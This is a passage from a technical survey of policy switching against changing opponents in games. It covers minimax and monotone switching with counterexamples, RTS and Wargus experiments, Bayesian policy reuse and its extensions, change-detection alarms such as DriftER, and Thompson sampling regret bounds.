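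RTSplan won 78.1% of 800 games against opponents that each kept to one of the eight policies. It won at least 98 of 100 games against each of five policies, and 51 against each of two versions of Spread Attack, in which every group attacks the nearest base. It won only 31 against Hunter, which masses its groups and pursues the nearest enemy group. Yet Mass Attack, a policy in the library, beat Hunter in 93 of 100 games. Removing the planning delay raised RTSplan's wins against Hunter only to 45.

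Sailer blames excessive caution. RTSplan treated every tactic on the list as possible, no matter how the opponent had behaved so far. Sometimes every response lost to at least one tactic, and RTSplan then hesitated while its position got worse.

It is not clear that RTSplan did better than a good fixed policy. Sailer later added two policies to the list, one of which, Harass, attacks bases and retreats from armies. In Sailer's results for individual pairings, Harass won 625 games, lost 169 and drew 6 against the eight other policies that do something. RTSplan, which could use Harass and nine other responses, won 614 and lost 186 against the same eight. But Harass almost always drew with an opponent that did nothing, while RTSplan beat that opponent every time, and nobody could have known beforehand that Harass was the policy to pick.

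### How much minimax switching can lose

In minimax policy switching, the agent follows the response with the smallest worst-case cost, max_φ C(π, φ)(s), and chooses again at every decision. Chang showed in 2006 that its worst-case cost satisfies

max_φ C(switching, φ)(s) ≤ min_π max_φ C(π, φ)(s) + γε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the largest difference, over all states, between the minimax cost and the lowest cost possible with a helpful opponent:

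ε = max_s [ min_π max_φ C(π, φ)(s) − min_π min_φ C(π, φ)(s) ].

The bound adds up the most that each new choice can lose. The agent's current response might achieve the lowest possible cost, while a new choice guarantees only the minimax cost. Each decision after the first can therefore lose up to ε, so the total discounted loss is at most ε(γ + γ² + …) = εγ/(1 − γ).

The bound is useless for the running example. With γ = 0.9, R guarantees a total of 60 and no response can earn more than 100, so ε is 40 and the bound allows a loss of 360. The loss can't exceed 100, because no response earns less than 0. The agent would choose R in every round and lose nothing compared with the best fixed response. But it would also stay with R however long the opponent kept to T1, because the simulations start from the present state and ignore the opponent's past play.

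*On Adversarial Policy Switching with Experiments in Real-time Strategy Games* (King, Fern and Hostetler, 2013) restates Chang's bound and uses a game with two decisions to show that switching can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The first decision, at state s0, has no cost. If the agent follows π_i and the opponent follows φ_j, the game moves to state s_ij. Both sides then choose again, and the agent incurs the cost below, where c is any positive number.

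| State | Response | Cost against φ1 | Cost against φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s11 | π1 | −1 | c + 1 |
| s11 | π2 | c | c |
| s12 | π1 | c + 1 | −1 |
| s12 | π2 | c | c |
| s21 | π1 | c | c |
| s21 | π2 | 0 | c + 1 |
| s22 | π1 | c | c |
| s22 | π2 | c + 1 | 0 |

If neither side switches, π1 has a cost of −1 against both tactics and π2 has a cost of 0, so π1 is the minimax choice. The switching agent also begins with π1. If the opponent follows φ1, the game moves to s11, where the agent simulates again and finds a worst-case cost of c + 1 for π1 and c for π2. It switches to π2 and incurs a cost of c, though staying with π1 would have given −1. The switch therefore loses c + 1, which equals ε in this game and is exactly the loss the bound allows with one decision after the first and no discounting.

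The agent loses so much because it ignores evidence about the opponent's policy. The game can reach s11 only if the opponent followed φ1 at the start. If the opponent never switches, it will follow φ1 again, and π1 is certain to yield −1.

All of this holds only if the opponent never switches. If it moves from φ1 to φ2 after the first step, the fixed policy π1 incurs a cost of c + 1, while the switching agent incurs c. Against an opponent that is free to switch, no method of choosing between π1 and π2, even at random, guarantees a cost below c. Minimax switching therefore does as well as possible in this game against an opponent that may switch, but very badly against one that doesn't.

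That is partly luck, as a variant of the game shows. Suppose π2 has a cost of 0 in s21 and s22 whatever the opponent does, so an agent that keeps to π2 always incurs a cost of 0. At s0 the simulations still give −1 for π1 and 0 for π2. The switching agent therefore begins with π1 and ends up with a cost of c, whether or not the opponent switches.

### Monotone switching

King and colleagues' remedy has the agent remember c*, the worst-case cost it calculated when it chose its current response. At each decision, the agent computes the minimax cost from the present state. If this is below c*, the agent switches to the minimax response and lowers c* to that cost. Otherwise it changes nothing. They call this monotone switching because c* never rises. In their counterexample, c* is −1 after the first choice and the minimax cost at s11 is c, so the agent keeps π1. Its cost is then −1 if the opponent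 does not switch and c + 1 if the opponent does.

The theorem covers any Markov game of fixed length. If the simulator's estimate for every pairing in every state is within δ of the true value, then the worst-case cost of monotone switching over the tactics in the library is at most 2δ above that of the best fixed response.

King and colleagues sketch a proof by induction on the number of steps at which the agent may switch. If the agent may choose only at the start, it follows one response throughout, and errors of up to δ in each of two estimates can make that response at most 2δ worse than the best. The induction then adds one more step at which the agent may choose. If the agent keeps its response, the earlier bound still applies. If it switches, its new cost is below c* + δ, and c* was never more than the original minimax cost plus δ.

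The argument works when nothing in the game is random. Each tactic then leads to a single course of play, along which the current response costs at most c*, apart from simulation error. Every switch lowers c*, so the final cost can't exceed the first c*. Simulation errors don't build up, however often the agent switches.

With chance in the game, the theorem is false. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Chance leads to state A or state B, each with probability 1/2, and the agent then pays:

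| State | Response | Cost against φ1 | Cost against φ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | π1 | 100 | −100 |
| A | π2 | 100 | 100 |
| B | π1 | −100 | 100 |
| B | π2 | −1 | −1 |

Before the chance move, π1 has an average cost of 0 against either tactic and π2 has an average cost of 49.5, so the agent chooses π1, with c* = 0. In A, both responses have a worst case of 100, so it keeps π1. In B, π2 has a worst case of −1, which is below c*, so it switches. Against φ1, its cost is therefore 100 in A and −1 in B, an average of 49.5. By the theorem, this average would be at most 0 with an exact simulator. If a larger number M replaces 100, the average cost becomes (M − 1)/2, which grows without limit as M increases.

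The sketch goes wrong because it treats states one at a time. π1's cost of 0 against φ1 is the average of 100 in A and −100 in B. By switching in B, the agent gives up the −100 that would have offset the 100 in A. The sketch relies on the earlier bound in A, where the agent doesn't switch, but that bound limits only the average cost over A and B, not the cost in A.

An earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Policy Switching with Application to RTS Games* (2012), states the theorem only for deterministic transitions and conjectures that it holds in general. The example refutes that conjecture. Even the 2012 version needs another condition, because it allows random policies. If π1 and π2 both begin by tossing a coin between two actions, one leading to A and the other to B, the transitions are deterministic but all the costs are the same as before, so the theorem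 still fails. It holds if the transitions and the policies on both sides are all deterministic.

A stricter rule gives a guarantee that survives chance. Let the agent switch from π to π′ in state s only if

C(π′, φ)(s) ≤ C(π, φ)(s) for every tactic φ in the library.

If the opponent keeps to one tactic φ, the agent faces a one-agent problem, and no switch under this rule raises its expected cost. That cost is therefore at most what its first response would have cost against φ. Since this holds for every φ, the agent's worst case is no higher than the minimax cost. In the example, the rule forbids the switch in B, because π2 costs 99 more than π1 against φ1. If the estimates may be wrong by δ, the agent should require an estimated cost reduction of at least 2δ against every tactic before switching. Otherwise small losses could add up over many switches.

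The drawback is that the agent will rarely switch. If its current response is better than every other against some tactic, the agent can't switch.

A looser rule uses the running credit from safe exploitation. For each tactic φ, the agent starts with a credit equal to the minimax cost minus the cost of its first response against φ. A switch may raise the agent's expected cost against φ by at most the current credit for φ. The agent subtracts each increase from that credit and adds each decrease. The increases against φ, net of decreases, therefore never exceed the starting credit, so the worst case again stays at or below the minimax cost.

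### When the opponent can switch too

These guarantees assume an opponent that keeps to one tactic, which is strange for a method meant to deal with changing opponents. Suppose the opponent in the chance example picks its tactic after seeing whether the game is in state A or B. The fixed policy π1 then costs 100 in both states, while monotone switching still averages 49.5.

The one-agent guarantee extends to switching opponents if the agent computes a different worst case. Let W^π(s) be the cost of π from state s against an opponent that chooses the most damaging tactic at every step. Against this opponent, an agent that in each state follows the response with the lowest W does at least as well as the best fixed response. The proof uses the one-agent inequality with the worst tactic in place of the average over next states, and it works because W, like V, satisfies a one-step equation. The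 worst case over fixed tactics doesn't satisfy such an equation, since the worst tactic from s0 may not be the worst from s11.

Chang and Chong (2005), in *On Solving Controlled Markov Set-Chains via Multi-Policy Improvement*, proved a result of this sort for parallel rollout. In their model, an adversary picks new transition probabilities at every step, within known limits. When parallel rollout selects actions for the worst case, its worst-case value is at least as good as that of every policy it combines.

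W is much harder to compute than a table of pairings. With nine tactics and ten decisions, the opponent has 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of tactics, and an agent can avoid checking each one only if the game has few enough states. Sailer tried letting both sides change policy during a simulation, but every entry in the table then needed a full table of its own. With eight policies and a single change, this required 4,096 simulations instead of 64, which was too slow for real-time play. *Game Tree Search Based on Non-Deterministic Action Scripts in Real-Time Strategy Games*, by Barriga, Stanescu and Buro, describes a later method, Puppet Search, which reduces the computation by looking ahead only over particular choice points in the scripts.

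The only switching opponent in Sailer's tests, apart from other versions of RTSplan, changed policy at random every five seconds. RTSplan beat it in 84% of games, and the fixed policies beat it in 77.8%. This is a weak test, because the random player didn't choose its tactics to counter RTSplan. The random player still won 15% of its games against RTSplan, which Sailer attributes to moves that the simulations couldn't predict.

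### Tests in Wargus

King and colleagues tried both switching rules in Wargus, a free real-time strategy game. They wrote nine policies, each of which sends set numbers of units, in order of priority, to the home base, the enemy base and the choke point between them. One of the "rush" policies sends five units to the home base, seven to the enemy base and three to the choke point. The agent used a fast, simplified simulator to compare the pairings.

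The agent played two sets of games. In one, the simulator itself served as the game, so the agent's estimates were exact. The other used the real game engine. The scores below are differences in the two sides' remaining hit points, and negative scores are wins for the agent. Each is the agent's worst result against the nine policies, none of which changed during a game.

| Map | Played in | Best fixed policy | Minimax switching | Monotone switching |
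|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2bases | simulator | 0 | −8,122 | −8,122 |
| the-right-strategy | simulator | 0 | −2,702 | −5,375 |
| 2bases | real engine | 630 | 242 | 749 |
| the-right-strategy | real engine | 86 | 588 | 814 |

With exact estimates, switching did far better than any fixed policy. The best fixed policy scored 0 because the maps are balanced and any policy can face itself. The theorem guarantees only that monotone switching scores at least 0, so gains of several thousand points go well beyond it. King and colleagues could not explain why monotone switching beat minimax switching on the second map, and thought the result might be a coincidence.

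None of these gains held up in the real engine. Minimax switching did better than the fixed policy on one map and worse on the other, and monotone switching did worse on both. The simulator predicted battles from the number and type of units but left out terrain, which matters a great deal in the real game. Its predictions for some pairings were consistently wrong, so the agent sometimes switched to a worse policy. An agent that chooses repeatedly has more chances to make this mistake than one that chooses only once.

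The theorem guarantees little here because its allowance of 2δ is probably large. On 2bases, monotone switching scored nearly 9,000 points worse in the real engine than in the simulator. If a single estimate can be wrong by even a tenth of that, 2δ is about 1,800 points, more than twice the largest difference between methods in the real engine.

In matches of 50 games against the best fixed policy, minimax switching won 49% on 2bases and 45% on the other map, and monotone switching won 45% and 42%. King and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, but 50 games give a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a real difference of ten points could easily have gone unnoticed. Both switching rules won every game against Wargus's built-in player on 2bases and 57% on the other map. King and colleagues do not report how the fixed policy did against the built-in player,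 so these wins are not evidence that switching helped.

### Shortening the list of tactics

Sailer's simulations, unlike those in Wargus, matched the game exactly, but guarding against tactics the opponent wasn't using held RTSplan back. A second version, RTSplan-O, therefore checks what the opponent has just done. It saves the state of the game, waits two seconds, then simulates those two seconds once for each policy the opponent might have followed. For each policy, it adds up the distances between the groups' simulated and actual positions. It keeps the policies whose total is less than half the average and builds its next table from those alone. If no policy qualifies, it uses the full list.

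RTSplan-O won 956 of 1,000 games against opponents that kept to one of the ten policies, while RTSplan had won about 78%. Against Hunter, RTSplan-O won 95 games in 100, up from RTSplan's 46. Against the eight policies that Harass faced above, RTSplan-O won 773 games, while Harass, the strongest fixed policy for which Sailer gives full results, won 625.

The improvement depends on the list including the opponent's tactic or a very similar one. When Sailer took Hunter off the list and then played against it, RTSplan-O won 37 games and lost 63, slightly worse than RTSplan without the check, which won 41 and lost 59. Against Spread Attack, RTSplan-O won 92 games when only one of the tactic's two versions was missing, because the other was similar enough to substitute for it. With both missing, it won 43 and lost 55. Sailer points out that a list based on the opponent's past behaviour always lags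 behind an opponent that changes.

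## Recognising the current tactic and noticing a change

RTSplan-O ruled out every opponent tactic that didn't fit the last two seconds of play. An agent can use the same kind of evidence more gradually by assigning a probability to each tactic in its library and updating these probabilities after each observation. It also needs no simulator during play if it has recorded in advance how well each response does against each tactic.

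### Bayesian policy reuse

The standard method of this kind is *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015), designed for an agent that faces an unfamiliar task with no time to learn a new policy. For example, a base station may be able to send out only a few drones before poachers leave a wildlife reserve. Here the unknown task is the opponent's tactic τ. Before play, the agent runs every response π against every tactic and stores two models. The performance model P(U | τ, π) is the distribution of the return U. The observation model P(σ | τ, π) is the distribution of a signal σ, which can be anything the agent observes during play that correlates with its return.

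Each episode then has four steps:

1. Choose a response, using the current belief β and the performance model.
2. Follow it for the whole episode.
3. Observe the signal σ.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule:

β_t(τ) = P(σ_t | τ, π_t) β_{t−1}(τ) / Σ_τ′ P(σ_t | τ′, π_t) β_{t−1}(τ′).

Trying one response once changes the estimates for every response in the library. In one of Rosman and colleagues' simulations, a robot golfer has four clubs and has practised at four distances, but can only see roughly how far its ball lands from the hole. On a hole 179 yards away, it hits the ball 35 yards too far with its longest club and registers "20 to 50 yards too far". This best fits the practice distance of 170 yards, so the robot switches to the club that suits 170 yards without trying the other two. That club is also the right one for 179 yards.

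The choice of signal affects the speed of recognition. In a simulated telephone service with 20 language models, the agent had to find the one that suited each caller. It lost least when it observed every step of the call, more when it observed only the reward at each step, and most when it observed only the total reward. It eventually found the right model in all three cases. In the running example, the payoffs stay hidden until the end, so the scout's report must be the signal.

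The largest test had 68 possible locations for the poachers and one drone policy for each. Three versions of the method settled on an answer in about 15 episodes, whereas trying each policy once would take 68. A fourth was faster, and two had not settled after 50 episodes. The fastest version also learned faster than UCB1, the bandit rule from the poker experiments, because UCB1 updates only its estimate of the policy it has just tried.

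The versions differ in how they choose a response. An agent that always plays the response with the highest expected return under its belief may never try the one that would reveal the tactic, so Rosman and colleagues tried rules that make the agent explore. One rule samples a tactic from the belief and plays the best response to it. The fastest, which they call expected improvement, picks the response most likely to beat the best current average.

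Neither rule can choose R in the running example. R is not the best response to either tactic, so the first rule never picks it. If the belief in T1 is 0.55, R has the best average, at 6, but it never earns more than 6. B1 earns more than 6 with probability 0.55, so the second rule plays B1, which earns 5.5 on average. (Expected improvement normally also weighs the size of the gain, which their formula leaves out.) Exploration has no value here, since the scout reports the same thing whichever response the agent plays.

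Two further rules also value a response for what it should reveal about the tactic. As published, their formulas first average the updated belief over all possible signals. One rule then measures how uncertain that average is, and the other calculates the best expected return under it. But the average of the updated beliefs is always the current belief:

Σ_σ P(σ) · P(σ | τ, π) β(τ) / P(σ) = β(τ) Σ_σ P(σ | τ, π) = β(τ).

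Every response therefore appears equally uninformative, and both rules choose the response with the highest expected return. To avoid this, the agent has to calculate the value of each possible updated belief before averaging those values.

### Why plain Bayes reacts too slowly

The update above assumes that the tactic never changes. In the running example, a "south" report is four times as likely under T2 as under T1, so it multiplies the odds on T2 by 4, and a "north" report divides them by 4. Ten "north" reports take the odds from even to 4^10 (1,048,576) to 1 in favour of T1. If the opponent then changes to T2, the odds return to even only when "south" reports since the change outnumber "north" reports by ten. Because the scout is wrong one time in five, that lead grows by an average of 0.6 a round, so it takes about 17 rounds on average to reach ten.

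The delay also grows with the length of the match. After L rounds of T1, "north" leads by about 0.6L reports, and it takes about L rounds of T2 to cancel that lead. If the opponent alternates between long phases of equal length, the belief becomes even again just as the opponent returns to T1. The agent therefore plays B1 nearly all the time and averages about 5 a round, less than it would by playing R.

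The remedy is to put the possibility of a change into the model. Let b be the belief that the last round's tactic was T2, and let h be the probability that the opponent changes tactic between rounds. Before the next report, the probability of T2 is

p = (1 − h) b + h (1 − b).

Bayes' rule then gives a new belief of

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)) = 4p / (1 + 3p) after "south", and p / (4 − 3p) after "north".

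With more than two tactics, the first step becomes p(τ′) = Σ_τ P(τ′ | τ) β(τ), and the second is the usual update.

Suppose h is 0.05. During a long run of "north" reports, b falls until b = p/(4 − 3p), where p = 0.05 + 0.9b. This gives 2.7b² − 2.95b + 0.05 = 0, so b settles at 0.017, and a longer run does not lower it further. The table shows how the belief changes over three contrary reports. Its last column uses the earlier result that R is best when the probability of T2 is between 0.4 and 0.6.

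| Contrary reports in a row | Belief in T2 for the round just reported | Probability of T2 next round | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | B1 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | B1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.56 | R |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | B2 |

The agent is now ready to change after three reports instead of eleven. It plays the robust response R for one round before completing the change, so a robust response can be useful inside a library as well as on its own.

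The agent doesn't need to know h precisely. Lowering h from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of contrary reports needed for belief in T2 to pass one half from two to five. Changing h by a factor of 4 changes that number by roughly one.

Some agents may also need to react less to their first observations. *GLEE* is a set of economic games that language models play through conversation. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent for these games that read too much into single offers. One offer moved its estimate of the opponent's patience from 0.819 to 0.92. The revised agent shrinks each update towards its previous belief, and shrinks it less as observations accumulate. After three consistent observations, the average error against an opponent outside its list of candidates fell from 0.053 to 0.023. This damping suits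 an agent that is still learning whom it faces, but it would have to stop before the opponent changed tactic, or it would add to the delay in noticing the change.

### BPR+: changes that leave no trace, and new tactics

*Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) adapts Bayesian policy reuse to opponents that switch. Its method, BPR+, adds a small constant so that no belief falls to zero. With a floor of 0.01, four contrary reports in the running example would raise belief in T2 above one half. The constant has much the same effect as a switch probability, but it doesn't distinguish likely changes from unlikely ones.

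A floor does not help if the agent sees no evidence of the change. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Against Bully, which always defects, the best response is to defect. If the opponent then changes to tit-for-tat, it copies the agent's defections, so the agent still sees only defection. It keeps earning 1 a round when it could earn 3 by cooperating. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016), in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*, call this effect shadowing. Blue's robots have a similar problem in capture the flag if they all stay at home, because they can't see whether red has stopped defending.

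The agent has to keep testing for changes in the opponent's tactic, which the same group calls drift exploration. In BPR+, the agent takes more exploratory actions when its recent rewards are low. Another algorithm, R-max#, records when the agent last tried each action in each state. If the agent has not tried an action in a state for a set number of rounds, the algorithm treats that action as earning the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it again. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, R-max# finds a near-optimal policy after a change, provided the opponent then keeps the same tactic for long enough. The time assumed in the proof grows with the square of the number of states and the cube of the planning horizon.

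Exploring reduces the agent's reward, and in a zero-sum game it can let the opponent punish the agent. It can also teach the opponent how the agent's strategies work. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) studies a player whose opponent learns about a strategy each time the player tries it, so a strategy's past wins may overstate its chance of winning again.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues supplied BPR+ with models of the strategies Bully, tit-for-tat and Pavlov. Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. The opponent switched from one strategy to another halfway through a 100-round game. When it went from tit-for-tat to Bully, BPR+ detected the switch within 3 rounds. An earlier method with the same models, a priori MDP-CL, took over 30 rounds because it explores at random until one model fits perfectly.

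The table shows average rewards per round over 100 games. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows what an agent would earn by playing tit-for-tat throughout, if both sides start by cooperating where their strategies allow it.

| Opponent's tactics | Perfect play | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration | A priori MDP-CL | Tit-for-tat throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully, tit-for-tat | 2.0 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
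| Bully, Pavlov | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Pavlov, tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Pavlov, Bully | 2.0 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.99 |
| Tit-for-tat, Bully | 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.99 |
| Tit-for-tat, Pavlov | 3.0 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

Drift exploration lowers the payoff by at most 0.05 a round in five of the pairings and raises it by 0.68 in the one with shadowing. Tit-for-tat, the fixed policy, does slightly better than BPR+ against four of the six opponents and better on average than a priori MDP-CL. BPR+ leads overall because of the two opponents that start with Bully, against which tit-for-tat gets stuck in retaliation. Tit-for-tat is a strong fixed policy because it responds to the previous move, which is enough to follow most of these changes.

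BPR+ can also add tactics to its library during play. It calculates the probability of its recent rewards under each known tactic. If the average over the last seven rounds is below 0.8 for every tactic, it treats the opponent's tactic as new. It then explores, counts how the opponent reacts in each situation, builds a Markov decision process from the counts and solves it for a best response. To recognise the tactic later, it also works out how the new response would do against the old tactics and how the old responses would do against the new one. The opponent must not change tactics again during this process.

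In one game, the opponent played tit-for-tat, Bully, Pavlov and Bully again for 100 rounds each, and BPR+ started with no model of Bully. BPR+ took about 60 rounds to learn a response when Bully first appeared, but only about 3 rounds to select that stored response when Bully returned. This is the clearest measurement of how much a library of stored responses helps when an opponent returns to an earlier tactic.

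The gains were smaller in longer games with changes every 200 rounds. In *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Rosman and colleagues, 2016), BPR+ averaged 2.24 a round when it knew all the tactics, and a priori MDP-CL averaged 2.18. When both started with no models, BPR+ averaged 2.17 and MDP-CL averaged 2.11. A 30-round delay matters much less in a 200-round phase than in a 50-round one.

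### Deep BPR+ and other versions

BPR+ relies on rewards, which may not distinguish between tactics. Suppose an agent and its partner get nothing unless the agent's response matches the partner's tactic. After a reward of zero, the agent can rule out the tactic it prepared for, but all the others remain equally likely. It may have to try them one by one, and the partner may switch tactics again before the agent finds the right one.

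Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, added evidence from the other player's moves. Their Deep BPR+ trains a neural network on those moves to estimate the current policy, τ̂_o, and compares it with the stored estimate τ̂ of each known tactic. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical policies. The weight of a tactic is

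p(τ) = Σ_i D(τ̂_o, τ̂_i) / D(τ̂_o, τ̂),

so a closer match gets a larger weight. Deep BPR+ multiplies this by the ordinary Bayesian update and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Zheng and colleagues justify the multiplication by treating the two kinds of evidence as independent, since one comes from rewards and the other from behaviour. But both come from the same episode, so if the other player happens to make unusual moves, these affect both its apparent policy and the agent's reward, and the product counts them twice. The weight is also a ratio of distances rather than the probability of the moves under each tactic, so the result is more a useful score than a true posterior probability.

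Deep BPR+ was compared with BPR+ in two cooperative games and a competitive soccer game, all on small grids. The other player had six policies in one cooperative game and five in each of the other two games. Deep BPR+ identified the current policy more often than BPR+ in all three. As the policy changes became more frequent, the accuracy of BPR+ fell sharply, while that of Deep BPR+ stayed fairly high. Both methods could change their response only between episodes.

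In a second test, two of the other player's policies were initially unknown to the agent. Deep BPR+ stores its responses in one network with shared early layers and a separate output section for each response. To learn a new response, it starts from the shared layers and a fresh output section. This was faster than learning from scratch and more reliable than starting from one old response, which sometimes led the agent to explore in the wrong direction. The other player kept each known policy for 5 to 20 episodes, but it kept each unknown one until the agent had finished learning, which a real adversary would have no reason to do.

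Several other papers extend Bayesian policy reuse. In *Towards a Fast Detection of Opponents in Repeated Stochastic Games*, Hernandez-Leal and Kaisers combined it with Pepper, a learning method for repeated games, for agents that meet one opponent after another. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) deals with the observation model in deep reinforcement learning, and *Efficiently Detecting Non-Stationary Opponents* (2022) deals with partial observability. Bayes-ToMoP, from *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018), addresses opponents that also reason about the agent.

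### Explicit alarms

An agent can keep a single model of the opponent and discard it when it no longer fits the opponent's behaviour, instead of revising a belief. This approach needs no library of opponent models, but the agent must learn a new model each time it discards the old one.

MDP-CL detects switches by comparing models of the opponent at fixed intervals. The agent plays at random for w rounds, models the opponent as a Markov decision process from what it has seen, and follows the best policy for that model. Every w rounds, it builds a second model from recent play. If the two differ by more than a threshold κ, it discards both and starts again. The agent can't detect a switch between comparisons, so w limits how quickly it can respond. A smaller w gives each model less data, so the models differ by chance more often and κ must be higher.

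*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) describes how DriftER checks its model at every step. The agent predicts the next state of the game and records whether the prediction was right. It then uses the Wilson score to calculate a 95% confidence interval for its error rate. If the upper limit rises n times in a row, the agent concludes that the opponent has changed.

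The rule is simpler than it looks. After e errors in i predictions, the upper limit θ satisfies

iθ − e = 1.96 √(iθ(1 − θ)).

It follows that θ rises after every wrong prediction and falls after every correct one, except that it stays at 1 until the agent's first correct prediction. DriftER therefore raises the alarm after n wrong predictions in a row, and the confidence interval does not affect when this happens.

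Hernandez-Leal and colleagues state as a theorem that DriftER detects a change with probability 1 − δ if n is of order log δ / log ε, where ε is the highest probability that the opponent makes a mistake or explores at any step. With this n, the chance that an unchanged opponent makes n mistakes in a row, ε^n, is about δ. The condition limits false alarms at any one moment but not the detection delay. It also can't ensure detection, because a shadowed change causes no errors.

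The running example shows the trade between the two kinds of error. Suppose the agent plays B1 or B2 and changes to the other after n contrary reports in a row. If each report is contrary with probability q, the average wait for n in a row is

(1 − q^n) / (q^n (1 − q)).

q is 0.8 after a real change and 0.2 otherwise. The payoffs below are exact long-run averages against an opponent that switches tactics with the same probability every round.

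| Contrary reports required | Average delay | Average rounds to a false alarm | Payoff, phases of 5 rounds | Payoff, phases of 20 rounds | Payoff, phases of 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 6.80 | 7.70 | 7.94 |
| 2 | 2.81 | 30 | 6.46 | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| 3 | 4.77 | 155 | 5.96 | 8.11 | 9.32 |

Each extra report makes false alarms at least five times rarer but adds 1.5 to 2 rounds to the delay, so the best n depends on how long the tactics last. With phases of five rounds, an agent that waits for three reports earns slightly less than R, even though it almost never raises a false alarm.

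This fits the earlier break-even: switching beats R only if the delay d is less than 0.4N, where N is the number of rounds that a tactic lasts. More generally, let the right response earn g, the wrong one w and the robust one r. Switching is then better when

d/N < (g − r)/(g − w).

The agent has less time to detect a switch if the robust response earns more or a mistake loses more. If R earned 8 instead of 6, the agent would have to react within a fifth of the phase. Rounds lost to false alarms, exploration or learning a new response count in the same way.

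A selector that tracks the belief with the correct h earns at least as much as any rule in the table. In this example, the agent's choices don't affect the opponent or the scout, so it does best by taking the highest expected payoff each round. An alarm rule may still be better if the agent has no models of the tactics or no idea of h. The two approaches can be combined, as in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which uses Bayesian change detection to decide when a reinforcement learner should start afresh. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026), players test whether their belief still fits what the others are doing and draw a new one if it doesn't. They sometimes replace a belief that passes the test, though less often when they expect a high payoff from it.

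Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, in *Learning Against Non-Stationary Opponents in Double Auctions*, compared MDP-CL with an earlier form of DriftER, which looks for a set number of rises within the last n steps. They used PowerTAC, a simulated energy market, where the opponent raised its bidding limit from 20 to 34 after 100 of 250 time slots. Over ten runs, DriftER took an average of 33.2 slots to detect the change and MDP-CL took 85.0. Both then spent 25 slots learning a new model. DriftER therefore lacked a suitable response for about 39% of the 150 slots after the change, and MDP-CL for about 73%.

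DriftER detected changes faster and traded more energy than MDP-CL, 4.4 units to 2.9, but it did not earn a higher profit. Its average profit score against this opponent was 253.0, and MDP-CL's was 261.3. When the opponent's bids also varied at random, the scores were 255.9 and 260.1. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. DriftER held its opponent to a lower profit, and it was the only method whose profit clearly exceeded the opponent's in both tests.

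### A bound on the cost of noticing late

*Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) gives a bound on how much reward the agent loses when it uses an algorithm called TSMG. DriftER's theorem gives no such bound. The opponent plays for T steps, divided into ℓ phases, and keeps to one policy in each phase. The agent does not know the policies or when they change, but it knows a family that contains them all, such as mixtures of four known strategies, and starts with a prior over the family's parameters.

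TSMG divides play into epochs of at least L steps. An epoch ends when the game next returns to a chosen starting state. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw one set of parameters at random from the current posterior.
2. Compute the best policy against an opponent with those parameters, and follow it for an epoch.
3. Update the posterior after each of the opponent's actions.
4. At the end of the epoch, compare the opponent's behaviour with that in the epoch before. If it differs by more than a threshold b, reset the posterior to the prior.

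The first three steps are Thompson sampling, an old method for balancing exploration and reward. It is much the same idea as drawing a tactic from the belief in Bayesian policy reuse. In the fourth step, the agent measures how often the opponent took each action in each state. For every state, it adds up the absolute differences between the action frequencies in the two epochs, then compares the largest of these sums with b. Each sum ranges from 0 to 2. If the opponent attacked in 90% of its visits to some state in one epoch and 30% in the next, and otherwise defended, the sum for that state is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

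A change late in an epoch barely affects that epoch's frequencies, so the test may miss it. The opponent uses the new policy throughout the next epoch, so the second comparison should detect the change.

The guarantee holds under three main conditions. Each phase must last at least two epochs and be long enough for Thompson sampling to learn the opponent's policy. Successive policies must differ enough for some threshold b to separate real changes from sampling noise. The game must keep returning to the starting state under every policy the agent might choose. The opponent is also assumed to be oblivious, meaning that it fixes its policies and when it will change them in advance.

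Regret here means the reward lost compared with an agent that knows every policy and every change time, and plays the best response throughout. This is a more demanding benchmark than the best fixed policy. The expected regret of TSMG is at most of order

ℓ + √(ℓT log(T log T)).

The main term comes from Thompson sampling, which loses about √ν in a phase of ν steps, ignoring logarithms. Over ℓ phases totalling T steps, these losses add up to at most about ℓ√(T/ℓ) = √(ℓT), the value when all phases are equally long. The threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm, or of missing a change twice, to about 1/√(ℓT) per phase. Such a mistake can lose at most T, so over ℓ phases these mistakes add about another √(ℓT). The remaining term, ℓ, accounts for the delay of up to two epochs after each change.

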